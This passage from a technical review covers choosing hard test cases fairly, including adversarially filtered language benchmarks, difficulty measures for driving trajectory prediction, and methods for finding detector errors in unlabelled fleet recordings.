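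Training the original network, a ResNet-50, on more examples of the same kind barely helped. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it further on 80 percent of ImageNet-A, and its accuracy on the other 20 percent stayed below 2 percent. Pretraining it on a general collection about ten times the size of ImageNet raised its accuracy to 11.4 percent. The photographs were very hard for a ResNet-50 in 2019, mostly because of the model and its training.

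### Filtered language tests

Researchers call this method adversarial filtering. They take a large pool of examples and remove those that a chosen model finds easy. SWAG, a language test built this way, also did not stay hard for new models. Taori and colleagues report that the best model scored 59 percent on it at publication, compared with 85 percent for a human expert, and that a new model called BERT scored 86 percent two months later.

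The most thorough check of whether such tests are fair is by Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the filter on four datasets, and scored all 18 models on every filtered set. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another. The other two ask multiple-choice questions that call for common sense. The filtering worked like this:

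1. Partly train the filtering model on the task, and use it to turn each example into an embedding.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random subsets of the embedded training examples.
3. Remove every test example that more than a set share of these classifiers get right.
4. Remove the easiest training examples too, and repeat until few are left to remove.

Filtering with a stronger model lowered the scores of nearly all the models tested. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45 percent, where chance is about 33 percent. The weakest models instead did slightly better on three of the datasets as the filters became stronger.

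The scores also moved closer together. On MNLI and SNLI they fell between roughly 35 and 45 percent, and the order of the models changed from one filter to the next. Chance alone could cause much of this reordering. If 500 examples were left after filtering, a score of 40 percent would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, which would span most of the range between the best and worst models. On the multiple-choice datasets, where scores stayed well above random guessing, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order again depended on the filter.

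Filtering also penalised models built from the same pretrained network as the filter. They nearly always fell in the ranking, usually by several places. Random reshuffling would also lower the top models, since they have no room to rise, but it would raise some of those near the bottom. Phang and colleagues found no model that rose on a test filtered by its own pretrained network. This bias is a milder form of the circular selection in the opening example.

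The same bias appears when people write the examples. For a test called ANLI, writers tried to fool a particular model and could see at once whether they had succeeded. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large, which later scored clearly below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored about at chance. Random guessing would have beaten RoBERTa-Large, so a higher score on these rounds doesn't necessarily show a better understanding of language.

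Stronger filters also kept more of the examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Some may have been ambiguous and others mislabelled. Using several filtering models together might reduce the penalty for any one of them, but Phang and colleagues warn that it wouldn't solve this problem, because every filter they tried disproportionately kept such examples. If every model's prediction differs from a wrong label, the example will pass any number of filters, so reviewers still have to check the labels.

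### Rules for a fair mined test set

To compare models fairly, a tester should choose the hard examples using several models that are not in the comparison. These models should differ in design, developer and training data, because related models share errors. Since some models have larger errors than others, averaging each input's rank across the models is better than averaging its raw error. If a team has no spare models, it can score each candidate on examples that only the others chose, but the candidates are then tested on different examples, and small differences between their scores mean little. Reporting each model's own worst 1 percent, as Rao and colleagues did, avoids favouring any model, but it also compares the models on different inputs.

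A team should not measure a weakness on the same data it used to find it. Testing on fresh examples of the failure mode, chosen without looking at any model's errors, removes both the circularity and the regression to the mean. To judge a fix, the team should also test a retrained copy of the old model.

Mined scores are best reported alongside results on the full, unselected data. ImageNet-A magnifies small differences in general accuracy between models, while heavily filtered MNLI almost removes them, so neither score is easy to interpret alone.

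Nobody should read the error rate on a mined set as a failure rate in use. Suppose the mined set is 5 percent of a fleet's recordings, and a detector fails on 40 percent of it and on 1 percent of everything else. Its overall failure rate on the recordings is

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0295,

or about 3 percent. This calculation needs the mined set's share of the data and an error rate for the remainder, so a tester should record both. For ImageNet-A it is impossible, because students picked the final photographs by hand. The 80 dragonflies are about one in a thousand of those downloaded, and a ResNet-50's 98 percent error rate on the whole set gives no idea how often it would fail on the next dragonfly.

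## Can difficulty in driving be measured without the tested model's errors?

A fair comparison of prediction models needs hard cases chosen without using any of the models being compared, since a model looks worst on a list of its own failures. To find such cases, researchers have ranked recorded paths by the error of a very simple reference model, by how rare the path is, by how far apart similar drives end up, and by fixed rules about speed and turning. All of these rankings use the recording of what happened next, but none requires the tested model's output.

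### The Kalman filter as a reference model

Labelling the difficulty of each path in a dataset by hand was not practical, so Makansi and colleagues measured it by the error of a Kalman filter. The filter is a method from 1960 for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements.

The filter keeps an estimate of a road user's position p and velocity v. At each step of length Δt, it assumes that the velocity has not changed, then corrects the result with the newly measured position z:

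predicted position = p + v·Δt,

corrected position = predicted position + K·(z − predicted position).

The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the measurements are precise. If the filter predicts that a car will be at 21.0 metres and the sensor puts it at 21.4, a gain of 0.5 gives 21.2. The filter also raises its estimate of the car's speed, because the car got further than expected. Once the observed part of the path ends, the filter has no measurements to correct with, so it repeats the first step alone, which gives a straight line at constant speed. The difficulty of a path is the distance between this line and where the road user actually went.

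Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the filter extrapolates its path for six seconds, to a point 60 metres ahead. If the car brakes evenly to a stop over those six seconds, it ends 30 metres short of that point, so its difficulty is 30 metres. If it keeps the same speed and direction, its difficulty is close to zero.

Other teams have adopted the idea. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024), a framework that combines several driving datasets, calls the final displacement error of this line the "Kalman difficulty" and reports results separately for easy (below 30 metres), medium (30 to 50) and hard (50 to 100) paths. About 46 percent of vehicle paths in Argoverse 2 and 42 percent in nuScenes score below 10 metres, compared with 24 percent in Waymo's motion data. *LongComp* (2025) instead averages the filter's error at two, four and six seconds, and describes the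 result as a reasonably well-calibrated approximation of how hard a path is to predict. The braking car scores 30 metres under *UniTraj*'s definition and about 16 under *LongComp*'s, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* that assuming pedestrians would continue in a straight line at constant speed could outperform the best neural networks of the time.

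### The filter's ranking is not the model's

Makansi and colleagues tested prediction models on the paths that were hardest for the filter to predict. One was Trajectron++, a neural network that accounts for how nearby road users move. On ETH-UCY, a set of overhead recordings of pedestrians, its minFDE was 0.41 metres on average, 1.42 on the hardest 3 percent of paths, 1.51 on the hardest 2 percent and 1.23 on the hardest 1 percent.

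If the model's own errors had determined the ranking, the average could only have risen as the list got shorter. Here it falls at the end. Given the averages for the top 1 and top 2 percent, the second percent must average about 1.79 metres. By the same arithmetic, the third averages about 1.24. The filter found pedestrians who were about three times as hard as average for Trajectron++, but it put them in the wrong order. The team also tested two improved versions of the network, and both show the same reversal. On nuScenes, however, the error rose steadily towards the top of the filter's list.

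Feng and colleagues report a similar case. They trained a vehicle predictor called MTR on nuScenes alone and scored it by Brier-minFDE. It did slightly worse on medium paths than on hard ones. They then trained it on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's data together:

| Training data | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.73 | 4.52 | 4.25 |
| All three datasets | 2.23 | 2.97 | 4.20 |

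The error on medium paths fell by a third, while the error on hard paths hardly changed. The team attributes this to the combined data containing many more medium paths. The filter's scores were the same for both versions, so they could not have shown which errors more data would remove.

The filter differs from these models mainly in that it has no information about roads. If a car follows a bend with a radius of 50 metres at a steady 10 metres per second, after six seconds it is about 35 metres from the end of the filter's straight line. That makes it a medium case in *UniTraj*, yet a model with a map of the bend may predict the path almost perfectly. Conversely, if a car in a right-turn lane goes straight on, the filter's error is tiny, but a model that has learned that cars in turn lanes usually turn will probably be far off. A tester who uses only the filter's list will miss this failure.

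*Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* makes this objection in general terms: a filter's errors need not match the target model's. It marks a path as hard whenever the current model's minADE exceeds a threshold, and updates the list during training. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* also ranks by each model's own errors, because none of its several baseline models is an obvious reference.

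A stronger reference model is another option. Rao and colleagues use the final error of a trained Trajectron++ as one of three measures of difficulty, alongside collision risk and the complexity of the motion. Such a model can use information about other road users, so it won't rank every bend or overtaking manoeuvre among the most difficult cases. But it is more likely to make the same errors as the tested models, especially those that resemble it, which brings back some of the circular selection that a reference model was meant to avoid.

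### Training on the filter's hard cases

Makansi and colleagues measured difficulty mainly to improve training. They found that the hard cases were scattered among the easy ones in a network's embedding of the ETH-UCY paths. In one hard case, a pedestrian was following a group, but the embedding placed this person beside people who walked alone, and the network predicted much the same path for all of them. The team reasoned that if hard cases lay closer together, the network could learn what they had in common.

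They did this with a contrastive loss, which pulls selected pairs of examples together in the embedding and pushes others apart. For example i, the positives are the other examples in the batch whose difficulty scores are close to its own. With zᵢ for the embedding of example i and τ for a constant, the loss is

L_contrast = − average over positives j of log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ],

where k runs over every other example in the batch. The product zᵢ·zⱼ is large when two embeddings point the same way. Suppose the batch holds four other examples and one is a positive. If zᵢ·zⱼ/τ is 2 for the positive and 0 for the rest, the loss is 0.34. If it is 2 for one of the others and 0 for the positive, the loss is 2.34.

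Training on this loss alone is useless, because the network maps all the hard cases to one spot and loses the details it needs to predict a path. The team therefore minimised

L = L_prediction + w·L_contrast,

where w sets the strength of the pull. They compared the result with two common remedies for unbalanced data. Oversampling repeats the rare cases during training. Reweighting multiplies their loss instead. The team sorted the training paths into bins by filter error and gave each path a weight inversely related to the size of its bin, so a path in a bin of 10 counts a hundred times as much as one in a bin of 1,000.

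The table gives the average minFDE over all paths, followed by the average over the filter's top 1 percent. The plan-view tests use positions on the ground and give errors in metres. The camera-view tests use a model that predicts where an object's box will be in the camera image three seconds later, so their errors are distances within the image.

| Test | Ordinary training | Oversampling | Reweighting | Contrastive |
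|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY, plan view | 0.32 / 0.87 | 0.53 / 1.22 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.32 / 0.71 |
| nuScenes, plan view | 0.32 / 1.02 | 0.37 / 1.33 | 0.58 / 1.67 | 0.30 / 0.85 |
| nuScenes, camera view | 7.10 / 36.16 | 10.20 / 21.62 | 14.47 / 16.20 | 7.04 / 27.49 |
| Waymo, camera view | 6.39 / 27.32 | 10.48 / 19.69 | 14.00 / 16.44 | 6.49 / 24.09 |

Contrastive training lowered the error on the hard cases by 12 to 24 percent and left the average error almost unchanged. The Waymo figures come from models trained only on nuScenes, so the benefit carried over to new data.

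Oversampling raised the average error by 16 to 66 percent. In the two plan-view tests, it also raised the error on the hard cases, which Makansi and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a few repeated examples. Reweighting roughly doubled the average error in most tests, but in the camera-view tests it gave much lower errors on the hard cases than contrastive training did. After reweighting, the nuScenes camera model was nearly as bad on ordinary cases (14.47 on average) as on hard ones (16.20). Its hard-case error was still the lowest of any method in that test, so reweighting would look best if only the hard cases were reported.

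The contrastive gain depended on the strength of the pull. On the hardest ETH-UCY paths, the error was 0.84 metres with w = 20, 0.71 with w = 50 and 0.97 with w = 100, which is worse than ordinary training. The filter's scores determined both which examples counted as positives in training and which counted as hard in the test. The network clearly got better at paths that depart from a straight line, but the experiment doesn't show whether its own largest errors shrank, which limits what the results mean for error-based mining.

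Some cases that the filter rates as hard are impossible for any model to predict. In one failure the team describes, a pedestrian suddenly turned back and went left, which neither their network nor the others could predict. The filter gives such a pedestrian a high score for the same reason it gives one to a car on a bend.

### Common pasts with rare futures

In *Critical Example Mining for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction using Flow-based Generative Models*, Ding and Zhao (2024) call a vehicle's path hard if its past looks ordinary but the whole path, including the future, is rare. An example is the path of a driver who cruises along a motorway and then brakes sharply.

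They used 2,000 vehicle paths from NGSIM, a set of American motorway recordings made by overhead cameras. Each lasts eight seconds, of which a model observes three and predicts five. A program cuts the path into five segments and describes each with 26 numbers: the speeds and accelerations of the car and its neighbours, and its distance and relative speed to the vehicles ahead. One normalizing flow, the kind of density model used for rare vehicles at Waymo, learns how common each past is, and another learns how common each whole path is. The score is

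C = log p(whole path) − λ·log p(past),

and the lowest scores mark the hardest paths. Ding and Zhao set λ to 0.5. With that value, three invented paths compare as follows:

| Path | log p(past) | log p(whole path) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −60 | −55 |
| B | −40 | −60 | −40 |
| C | −40 | −90 | −70 |

A and B are equally rare as a whole, but A has the more common past, so it ranks as harder, as intended. The ranking of A and C is less expected. If λ were 1, the score would be roughly the log density of the future given the past, and A and C would tie at −50 because their futures are equally surprising. With λ at 0.5, C ranks as harder than A because C's past is rarer. The score therefore mixes surprise with rarity. This mixture worked better in practice, since the errors on the mined paths fell clearly when the team raised λ above 0.5.

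They then took the 100 paths (5 percent) that each ranking put first and ran RA-GAT, a neural predictor, on them:

| Ranking | RA-GAT's error compared with its average |
|---|---|
| Random | −4% |
| Rare past | +45% |
| Filter error | +99% |
| Rare whole path | +105% |
| Common past, rare whole path | +108% |

The lead over the filter is 9 points, measured on 100 paths without a confidence interval. It also depends on how the paths were cut into segments. The team tried six ways and kept the best, judging by the same kind of result. The other five gave increases between 39 and 99 percent, so only one setting beat the filter by a visible margin. For RA-GAT, taking the past into account added just 3 points over using the rarity of the whole path, but for a simpler network, V-LSTM, it raised the increase from 78 to 103 percent.

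A model can make twice its usual error on a list of paths even when most of them are not among its worst cases. Ding and Zhao's 100 paths included 29 percent of the worst 5 percent of paths for RA-GAT, 39 percent for V-LSTM and 28 percent for a third predictor, CS-LSTM. Chance would give 5 percent, so the score is informative, but it missed between 61 and 72 of each model's 100 worst paths. To see how the average error can still double, suppose a model's average error is 1 and its worst 5 percent average 4. A list with 30 of those worst cases and 70 paths with an error of 1.3 averages 2.1, which is 110 percent above the model's average.

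The similar figures for three predictors support Ding and Zhao's claim that the list isn't tied to one model. A path that is hard for all three is a reasonable candidate for a shared test set.

The study has two limitations. First, the score uses the five seconds that the model has to predict, so it can rank recordings but can't warn a moving car. A ranking by the rarity of the past alone would be available in time, but it found just 11 or 12 percent of each predictor's worst cases. Second, Ding and Zhao used the filter's top 5 percent as reference labels, of which their list recovered 41 percent, but they also used the filter as the baseline to beat. These uses conflict, because a method that matched the labels perfectly would produce the filter's own list and couldn't do better than it.

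Among individual paths, the score flagged a cancelled lane change and cars accelerating out of dense traffic. It missed a car that left the motorway at high speed, which a score based only on the rarity of the past path had flagged.

*CDKFormer* (2025) combines rarity with a model's errors. It scores each path by the square root of the product of difficulty and rarity, where difficulty is a trained model's average displacement error and rarity is based on how seldom paths end in the same place. A common path with a large error, or a rare path with a small one, gets only a moderate score. Unlike rarity alone, this score depends on a model, but it selects fewer strange paths that a model predicts easily.

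### How far similar drives diverge

A path can be ordinary and still be hard to predict, because another ordinary path might have followed from the same start. To measure this kind of difficulty, a researcher needs several recordings that begin in similar ways.

Amirian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *OpenTraj*, did this for pedestrians. For each observed past, their program weights all the recorded futures by how similar their pasts were and builds a probability distribution from them. The difficulty is the entropy of that distribution,

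H = −E[log p(future | past)].

If pedestrians with a given past all walk on in the same way, H is low. If half go left and half go right, and the two groups are well separated, H rises by log 2, or about 0.69. The rise is the same whether the groups end up 5 metres or 20 metres apart, although the wider split would cause far larger errors in metres.

The off-road benchmark that Nye, Triest and colleagues present in *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* measures the distance directly. They work with a full-sized all-terrain vehicle that predicts its own motion, so the steering and throttle commands are part of the input. The ranking has three steps:

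1. Compare every pair of recorded drives by their starting conditions and commands, and link the pairs that are nearly the same.
2. Divide the drives into groups in which every member is linked to every other.
3. Score each group by how far its paths diverge.

For a group of N drives with paths τ₁ to τ_N, the score is

d = (1 / (N(N − 1))) · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ d_H(τᵢ, τⱼ).

d_H is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. If a group has three drives and the distances between the pairs are 1, 4 and 5 metres, d is 3.3 metres. In one group from the data, the commands were similar, but a vehicle on flat dirt covered the least ground, while one on ice slid further and one on a downhill slope also went further.

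The team tested the ranking on about two hours of driving that they had kept out of training. They divided the drives into ten equal parts by group score and measured the errors of several models on each part. For every model, the worst-case error was highest in the part with the most divergent paths and lowest in the part with the least divergent, with a clear downward trend in between. No model's error went into the score, so this is good evidence that the score tracks difficulty.

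However, the divergence between drives with the same start and commands measures difficulty for models that receive only those two inputs. Such a model must predict the same path for all of these drives, so its error grows as they diverge. A model that also has a terrain map can distinguish ice from dirt, which probably explains why the models without one did so much worse in the most divergent tenth.

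Over the whole test set, the mean squared error of the predicted positions was 1.99 square metres for the model without a view of the terrain and 1.77 for the model with a camera image. It was 1.46 for a model that used a detailed overhead map once at the start, and 1.21 for the team's own model, which looks up the terrain under its predicted wheel tracks at every step. On snow, which was not in any model's training data, the errors of the last two models were 2.10 and 1.74.

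The differences were less clear when the models steered the vehicle. Nye and colleagues drove a hilly 524-metre course four times with each model and recorded how far the vehicle strayed from its intended line. The detailed maps could not run on board, so both map-based models used sparser ones.

| Model | Average distance from the line | Largest distance | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
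| No view of the terrain | 0.45 m | 3.35 m | 0 |
| Camera image | 0.65 m | 4.90 m | 0.75 |
| Map, read once | 0.43 m | 3.67 m | 0 |
| Map, read at every step | 0.60 m | 2.74 m | 0 |

The team's model had the smallest worst-case deviation but the second-largest average. Each model also drove a flat, faster course once, and the team's model was the only one of the four that needed an intervention. Nye and colleagues traced this to the controller, which had started to cut a corner even though the motion predictions were accurate. They conclude that prediction error and driving performance don't always go together. The team didn't use the divergence score to choose either course, so these runs don't test whether a vehicle drives worse on the benchmark's hard cases.

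The score also has limitations. All drives in a group share one score, so a drive that went as expected gets the same score as one that slid off to the side. The score also ignores timing, so two vehicles that follow the same line to the same point have a Hausdorff distance of zero even if one stopped halfway for two seconds. A drive without a close match forms a group of one, for which the score is undefined, and the strangest events are the least likely to have a match. During one of the team's drives, ice broke under the vehicle, its wheels dropped into the new rut, and every model overshot. If the data contain no other drive with the same start and commands, the benchmark can't rank that event.

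Road traffic adds another problem because the commands of other drivers are unknown. Grouping cars by past motion alone would put a car approaching a bend with one on a straight road. Their later paths would appear to diverge, even though a map would explain the difference. Adding the road layout to the grouping fixes this but leaves fewer matches for each car.

### Rules based on speed and turning

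The cheapest method is to decide in advance what hard driving looks like. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, did this for a closed-loop test called Hard100. They started from 913 scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives so that a model can steer through them. For each scene i, they computed

h = z(mean speed) + z(total change of heading),

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average of the 913 scenes, and both quantities come from the human driver's recorded path. The total counts left and right turns alike. They set aside 150 randomly chosen scenes as an ordinary test set, Origin150, dropped scenes in which the car moved less than 5 metres, and kept the 100 highest scores among the rest. That is at least the top 13 percent of the remaining scenes, so Hard100 is demanding rather than extreme.

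The team ran 14 versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses a path. One was the original, and the other 13 were made smaller by removing some of the network. Each version drove every scene twice. The scene score measures progress along the recorded route and is zero for any run in which the car leaves the road or causes a collision.

| Original model | Origin150 | Hard100 |
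|---|---|---|
| Scene score (0 to 1) | 0.750 | 0.510 |
| Runs that left the road | 7.0% | 26.5% |
| Runs with an at-fault collision | 4.0% | 3.0% |

All 14 versions had a lower scene score on Hard100 and left the road more often, but 13 of them caused fewer collisions. In the smaller version that collided most often, the collision rate fell from 18 to 2.5 percent. The versions are variants of one model, so their results aren't independent, and the collision counts are small (12 runs against 6 for the original). Still, the consistent pattern suggests that Hard100 makes it harder to stay on the road but easier to avoid collisions.

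The rule makes this plausible because queues and crowded streets have a low average speed, so scenes full of other road users tend to get low scores. Kim and colleagues point out that their selection emphasises speed and turning and doesn't sort scenes by collision risk. Hard100 is therefore the wrong test for deciding whether a model is safe around pedestrians.

The formula also adds up speed and turning over the whole scene, regardless of whether they occurred together. A drive with a fast, straight stretch followed by a slow right-angle turn can score as high as one that takes a bend at speed, although only the second puts much sideways force on the car. Multiplying speed by the rate of turning at each moment, then taking the largest value, would distinguish the two drives.

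Other rules use different features of the motion. Amirian and colleagues use, among other measures, the largest acceleration, the time left before two people would collide, and path efficiency. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance between a path's ends divided by the path's length, so someone who walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north has a path efficiency of 5/7, or 0.71. Feng and colleagues group vehicle paths by manoeuvre because 54 to 68 percent of the paths in their datasets go straight and hide the rest.

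Rules like these are easy to state and check, and unlike a filter's error, they give the engineer a named slice of the data. But a manoeuvre that sounds hard may not be hard for a given model. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on nuScenes alone, its Brier-minFDE was 5.17 on left U-turns and 2.58 on straight paths. After training on all three datasets, it was 2.10 on left U-turns and 2.31 on straight paths. These figures are rough because the data contain very few U-turns, but they show that which manoeuvres are hardest for a model can change with its training data.

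### Four scenes, four rankings

The measures capture different things, so they can disagree about the same scene. The table gives likely scores for four invented examples, assuming the density and divergence measures account for the road layout.

| Scene | Filter error | Surprise (density) | Divergence | Speed and turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car takes a long, fast bend, as every car does there | High | Low | Low | High |
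| A car goes straight on at a junction where half of all cars turn | Low | Low | High | Low |
| A car brakes hard on a straight street where cars rarely brake | High | High | Low | Low |
| A car passes slowly and steadily behind a cyclist, as cars usually do there | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A good prediction model should handle the bend, may well fail at the junction if it outputs only one path, and will probably miss the braking. That order of difficulty does not appear in any column. The cyclist scene scores low in every column because nothing unusual happened, although a half-metre error there could matter more than a 10-metre error on the bend.

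### What agreement with a model's errors can validate

Ding and Zhao, like Nye and colleagues, checked their measure by testing whether models made larger errors on the cases that scored high. *Quantifying the Complexity of Standard Benchmarking Datasets for Long-Term Human Trajectory Prediction* (2020) notes that no quantitative standard exists for judging such measures, and instead compares its ranking of datasets with that of *OpenTraj*. The two rankings put three datasets in the same order of complexity. Two unrelated rankings of three items would agree one time in six, so this is weak support.

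Agreement with model error shows that a measure carries information about difficulty, and the evidence is stronger when the models differ in design and nobody tuned the measure on their errors. But agreement can't be the only goal, because the measure that agrees best with a model's errors is the error itself, which a tester can compute directly. Testers use a separate measure to get a list of difficult cases that doesn't favour or penalise any of the models being compared, even though that list will miss some of each model's worst cases.

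Agreement also depends on how a team measures it. Averages over large groups, such as the tenths in the off-road test, can fall smoothly even when many individual drives are out of order. Overlap with the model's own worst cases, which was 28 to 39 percent, is a stricter test. A tester should report this overlap next to the rate expected by chance.

Tracking errors can make a case look difficult on every measure when it isn't. If the software swaps two pedestrians' identities, the recorded path jumps sideways. The filter's line then misses the path, which looks rare, diverges from similar paths, and changes heading sharply. The tested model also has a large error on this path, so every measure agrees with it. A list of cases chosen by these measures therefore needs the same label checks as a list of model errors.

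Scenes where the filter's error and the model's error differ can be more useful to a tester than scenes where they agree. Suppose a model is 8 metres off on a path that the filter predicts to within half a metre. The filter may have been lucky, for example because the car happened to go straight on at a junction. But if the filter does better across a group of similar paths, luck is an unlikely explanation. The observed motion was enough for a good prediction, so the model's errors on that group are at least partly reducible. An engineer can find such groups by subtracting the filter's error from the model's, as in the reducible-loss method, and looking for what the scenes with the largest differences have in common.

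## How are errors found in driving data that has no labels?

To rank errors, a tester needs a correct answer for every input, but a fleet of cars records far more than people can label. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) estimated that Tesla's cars would capture over 100 times more images in a day than the largest image dataset of the time. Developers therefore search unlabeled recordings for signs that tend to accompany an error, such as a pedestrian who vanishes from the detector's output for a tenth of a second and then returns.

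### The free label for prediction

Errors in predicting where road users will go are easy to find without labels, because the recording soon shows where they went. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, mentions comparing the model's predictions with what happened as one way of selecting data from the fleet (Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*).

However, the recorded paths come from tracking software, which makes mistakes. Small ones do little harm, since a box that jumps by 0.3 metres at the end of a path changes the final displacement error (FDE) by at most 0.3 metres. Software that processes a recording afterwards can also steady the boxes. In *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024), it raised one detector's stability score from 89.90 to 93.38, with the largest improvements in the boxes' position and size and the smallest in their heading.

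Objects that the tracker loses are a bigger problem. Suppose a bus hides a car two seconds into a six-second prediction, and the tracker loses the car. The prediction is 0.5 metres off at that point but would have been 6 metres off at the end, so scoring only the first two seconds makes a bad prediction look good. Dropping the case removes it from the list of errors, and trackers lose objects most often in dense traffic. If the tracker mistakes a different car for the original after the bus has passed, a good prediction gets a large error.

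Software can reconnect broken tracks. *Offline Tracking with Object Permanence* (2023) tests a program that does this for vehicles, partly by hiding stretches of human-labelled tracks, because real occlusions in the dataset were few and usually short. But the repaired stretch is a guess, and it can hide a model's mistakes. If the repair assumes smooth motion and a car swerved while hidden behind a bus, a prediction model that also assumes smooth motion will get a low error despite being wrong.

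For planners, the free label is the path that a human driver took. When the car drives itself, there is no such label, because the recording shows only what the planner did. This matters more as driverless fleets grow. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's driverless mileage now far exceeds its manually driven mileage.

### Objects that vanish for a few frames

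Driving recordings don't come with labels for the objects in front of the camera. But real objects don't suddenly vanish and reappear, so some perception errors can be found without labels. Kang and colleagues did this with model assertions, short programs that check a model's output for things that shouldn't happen. They wrote three for a vehicle detector running on video of a street at night. One fires when a vehicle disappears and returns within a set time, one when a vehicle appears only briefly, and one when three bounding boxes overlap heavily.

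The team checked 50 random alarms from each by hand. The detector had made a real error in 96 percent of the disappearances, 88 percent of the brief appearances and all of the triple overlaps. Some of the errors were boxes around the 94th percentile of the detector's confidence, which a search for uncertain outputs would have missed. (Disagreement among an ensemble can miss such errors too.)

These figures come from a detector trained on still photographs, which made many errors on the video and had a mean AP of only 0.344. An alarm is less likely to be correct when errors are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 contains an error, and a trigger fires on 80 percent of those frames and on 1 percent of the others. In 100,000 frames it raises 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 7 percent are correct.

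The check also needs frames close together in time. Kang and colleagues left it out of their test on nuScenes, whose labelled frames are half a second apart, because a vehicle can move too far between them.

### Disagreement between cameras or sensors

One experiment on nuScenes compared a lidar detector with a camera detector. A program projects the lidar detector's boxes into the camera image and raises an alarm when a box overlaps no camera detection. At least one of the detectors should then be wrong, and 49 of the 50 sampled alarms did involve a real error. The alarm doesn't show which detector made the error.

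Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Failing to Learn*, studied disagreement over time and between two cameras in more detail. They looked only for missed vehicles, reasoning that test drivers already notice false alarms when the car brakes for nothing. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the detector on every image from a pair of forward-facing cameras.
2. Collect candidates for missed vehicles. For the temporal cue, a tracker carries earlier detections forward, and any track without a matching detection in the current frame becomes a candidate. For the stereo cue, a program shifts each detection from the right image to its expected place in the left one, and any shifted box without a match there becomes a candidate.
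3. Use a classifier to judge whether each candidate is a real miss.

The third step is needed because trackers drift and because a car visible to the right camera may be hidden from the left one. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses 11 or 12 simple features, such as the candidate's position and size and how much other boxes overlap it. For the temporal cue, the overlap with other tracks and the confidence of those tracks mattered most, while the length of the candidate's own track mattered less.

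The team recorded 104 driving sequences in a video game, with 80,655 pairs of images and exact labels. They trained the tracker and classifier on 12 sequences and tested them on the other 92. Then they applied the whole system to KITTI's real street scenes without retraining it, and used KITTI's labels only to check the results. The table gives the average precision for identifying real misses among the KITTI candidates.

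| Detector | Temporal, every candidate flagged | Temporal, with classifier | Stereo, every candidate flagged | Stereo, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The widely quoted 0.94 is the best result in the table and comes from one detector and one cue. Flagging every candidate gave 0.87, so the classifier added 0.07. Better detectors gave better candidates, perhaps because they produced fewer stray boxes for the tracker to follow.

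More importantly, the 0.94 covers only the candidates, not all the cars that RRC missed. Adding the misses that were found to RRC's output raised its F1 score on KITTI from 0.840 to 0.875. If nearly all the boxes were correct in both cases, the share of cars found rose from about 72 to 78 percent, which would mean that the two cues together recovered only about a fifth of the cars RRC had missed.

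Ramanagopal and colleagues also ran the system on unlabelled drives through Oxford and mapped the predicted misses. Several junctions had about twice as many predicted misses per frame as others that looked similar. The map could help a team choose where to test, but busy junctions also have more misses per frame because there are more cars to miss. Dividing the misses by the number of tracked cars would make the comparison fairer.

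### A slower model that sees the whole recording

Comparing the output of a car's detector with that of an offline model can reveal errors without labels. The offline model can take hours and use later frames, while the car's detector must respond in a fraction of a second without them. If a pedestrian is a blur at 80 metres and unmistakable at 20, the offline model can identify the person in the later frames and follow the track back to the blur. The comparison then shows whether the car's detector missed the pedestrian at 80 metres.

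*Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) describes a lidar system that starts with an ordinary detector's boxes and tracks each object forwards and backwards in time, as human annotators do, even through periods when the object is hidden. This can recover objects that the detector missed in many frames, but only if it found them in at least one.

The offline model's label can also be wrong, so a disagreement is a candidate error. A reviewer should check it the same way as a large error measured against a human label.

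### Interventions and hard braking

A driver takeover or hard braking may indicate an error that affected the driving. In *Technically Speaking* (2022), the robotaxi developer Motional mentions using brake taps, swerves and safety-driver takeovers to choose scenarios for simulation. Foxglove, which sells software for inspecting robot data, reports that engineers at the British company Wayve filter logged events by operator intervention.

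*Prediction Error Scenario Mining for Machine Learning Models* (2023), a patent application, suggests two example thresholds: a planned path at least five feet (1.5 metres) from the ideal path, and unnecessary braking that slows the car by more than five miles per hour each second (about 2.2 metres per second squared).

It is hard to tell whether braking was unnecessary. Elluswamy describes a Tesla that braked at roughly 4 metres per second squared because the car ahead was spinning towards a barrier. That car then bounced off the barrier and back into the Tesla's lane. A trigger based on braking alone would have flagged the Tesla's braking, even though it was a good decision. A person or another model is needed to distinguish this case from braking for a shadow.

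The reverse failure is harder to notice. If the detector misses a pedestrian who is walking away from the road, nobody brakes or takes over, but the same detector might miss a pedestrian who steps into the road the next day.

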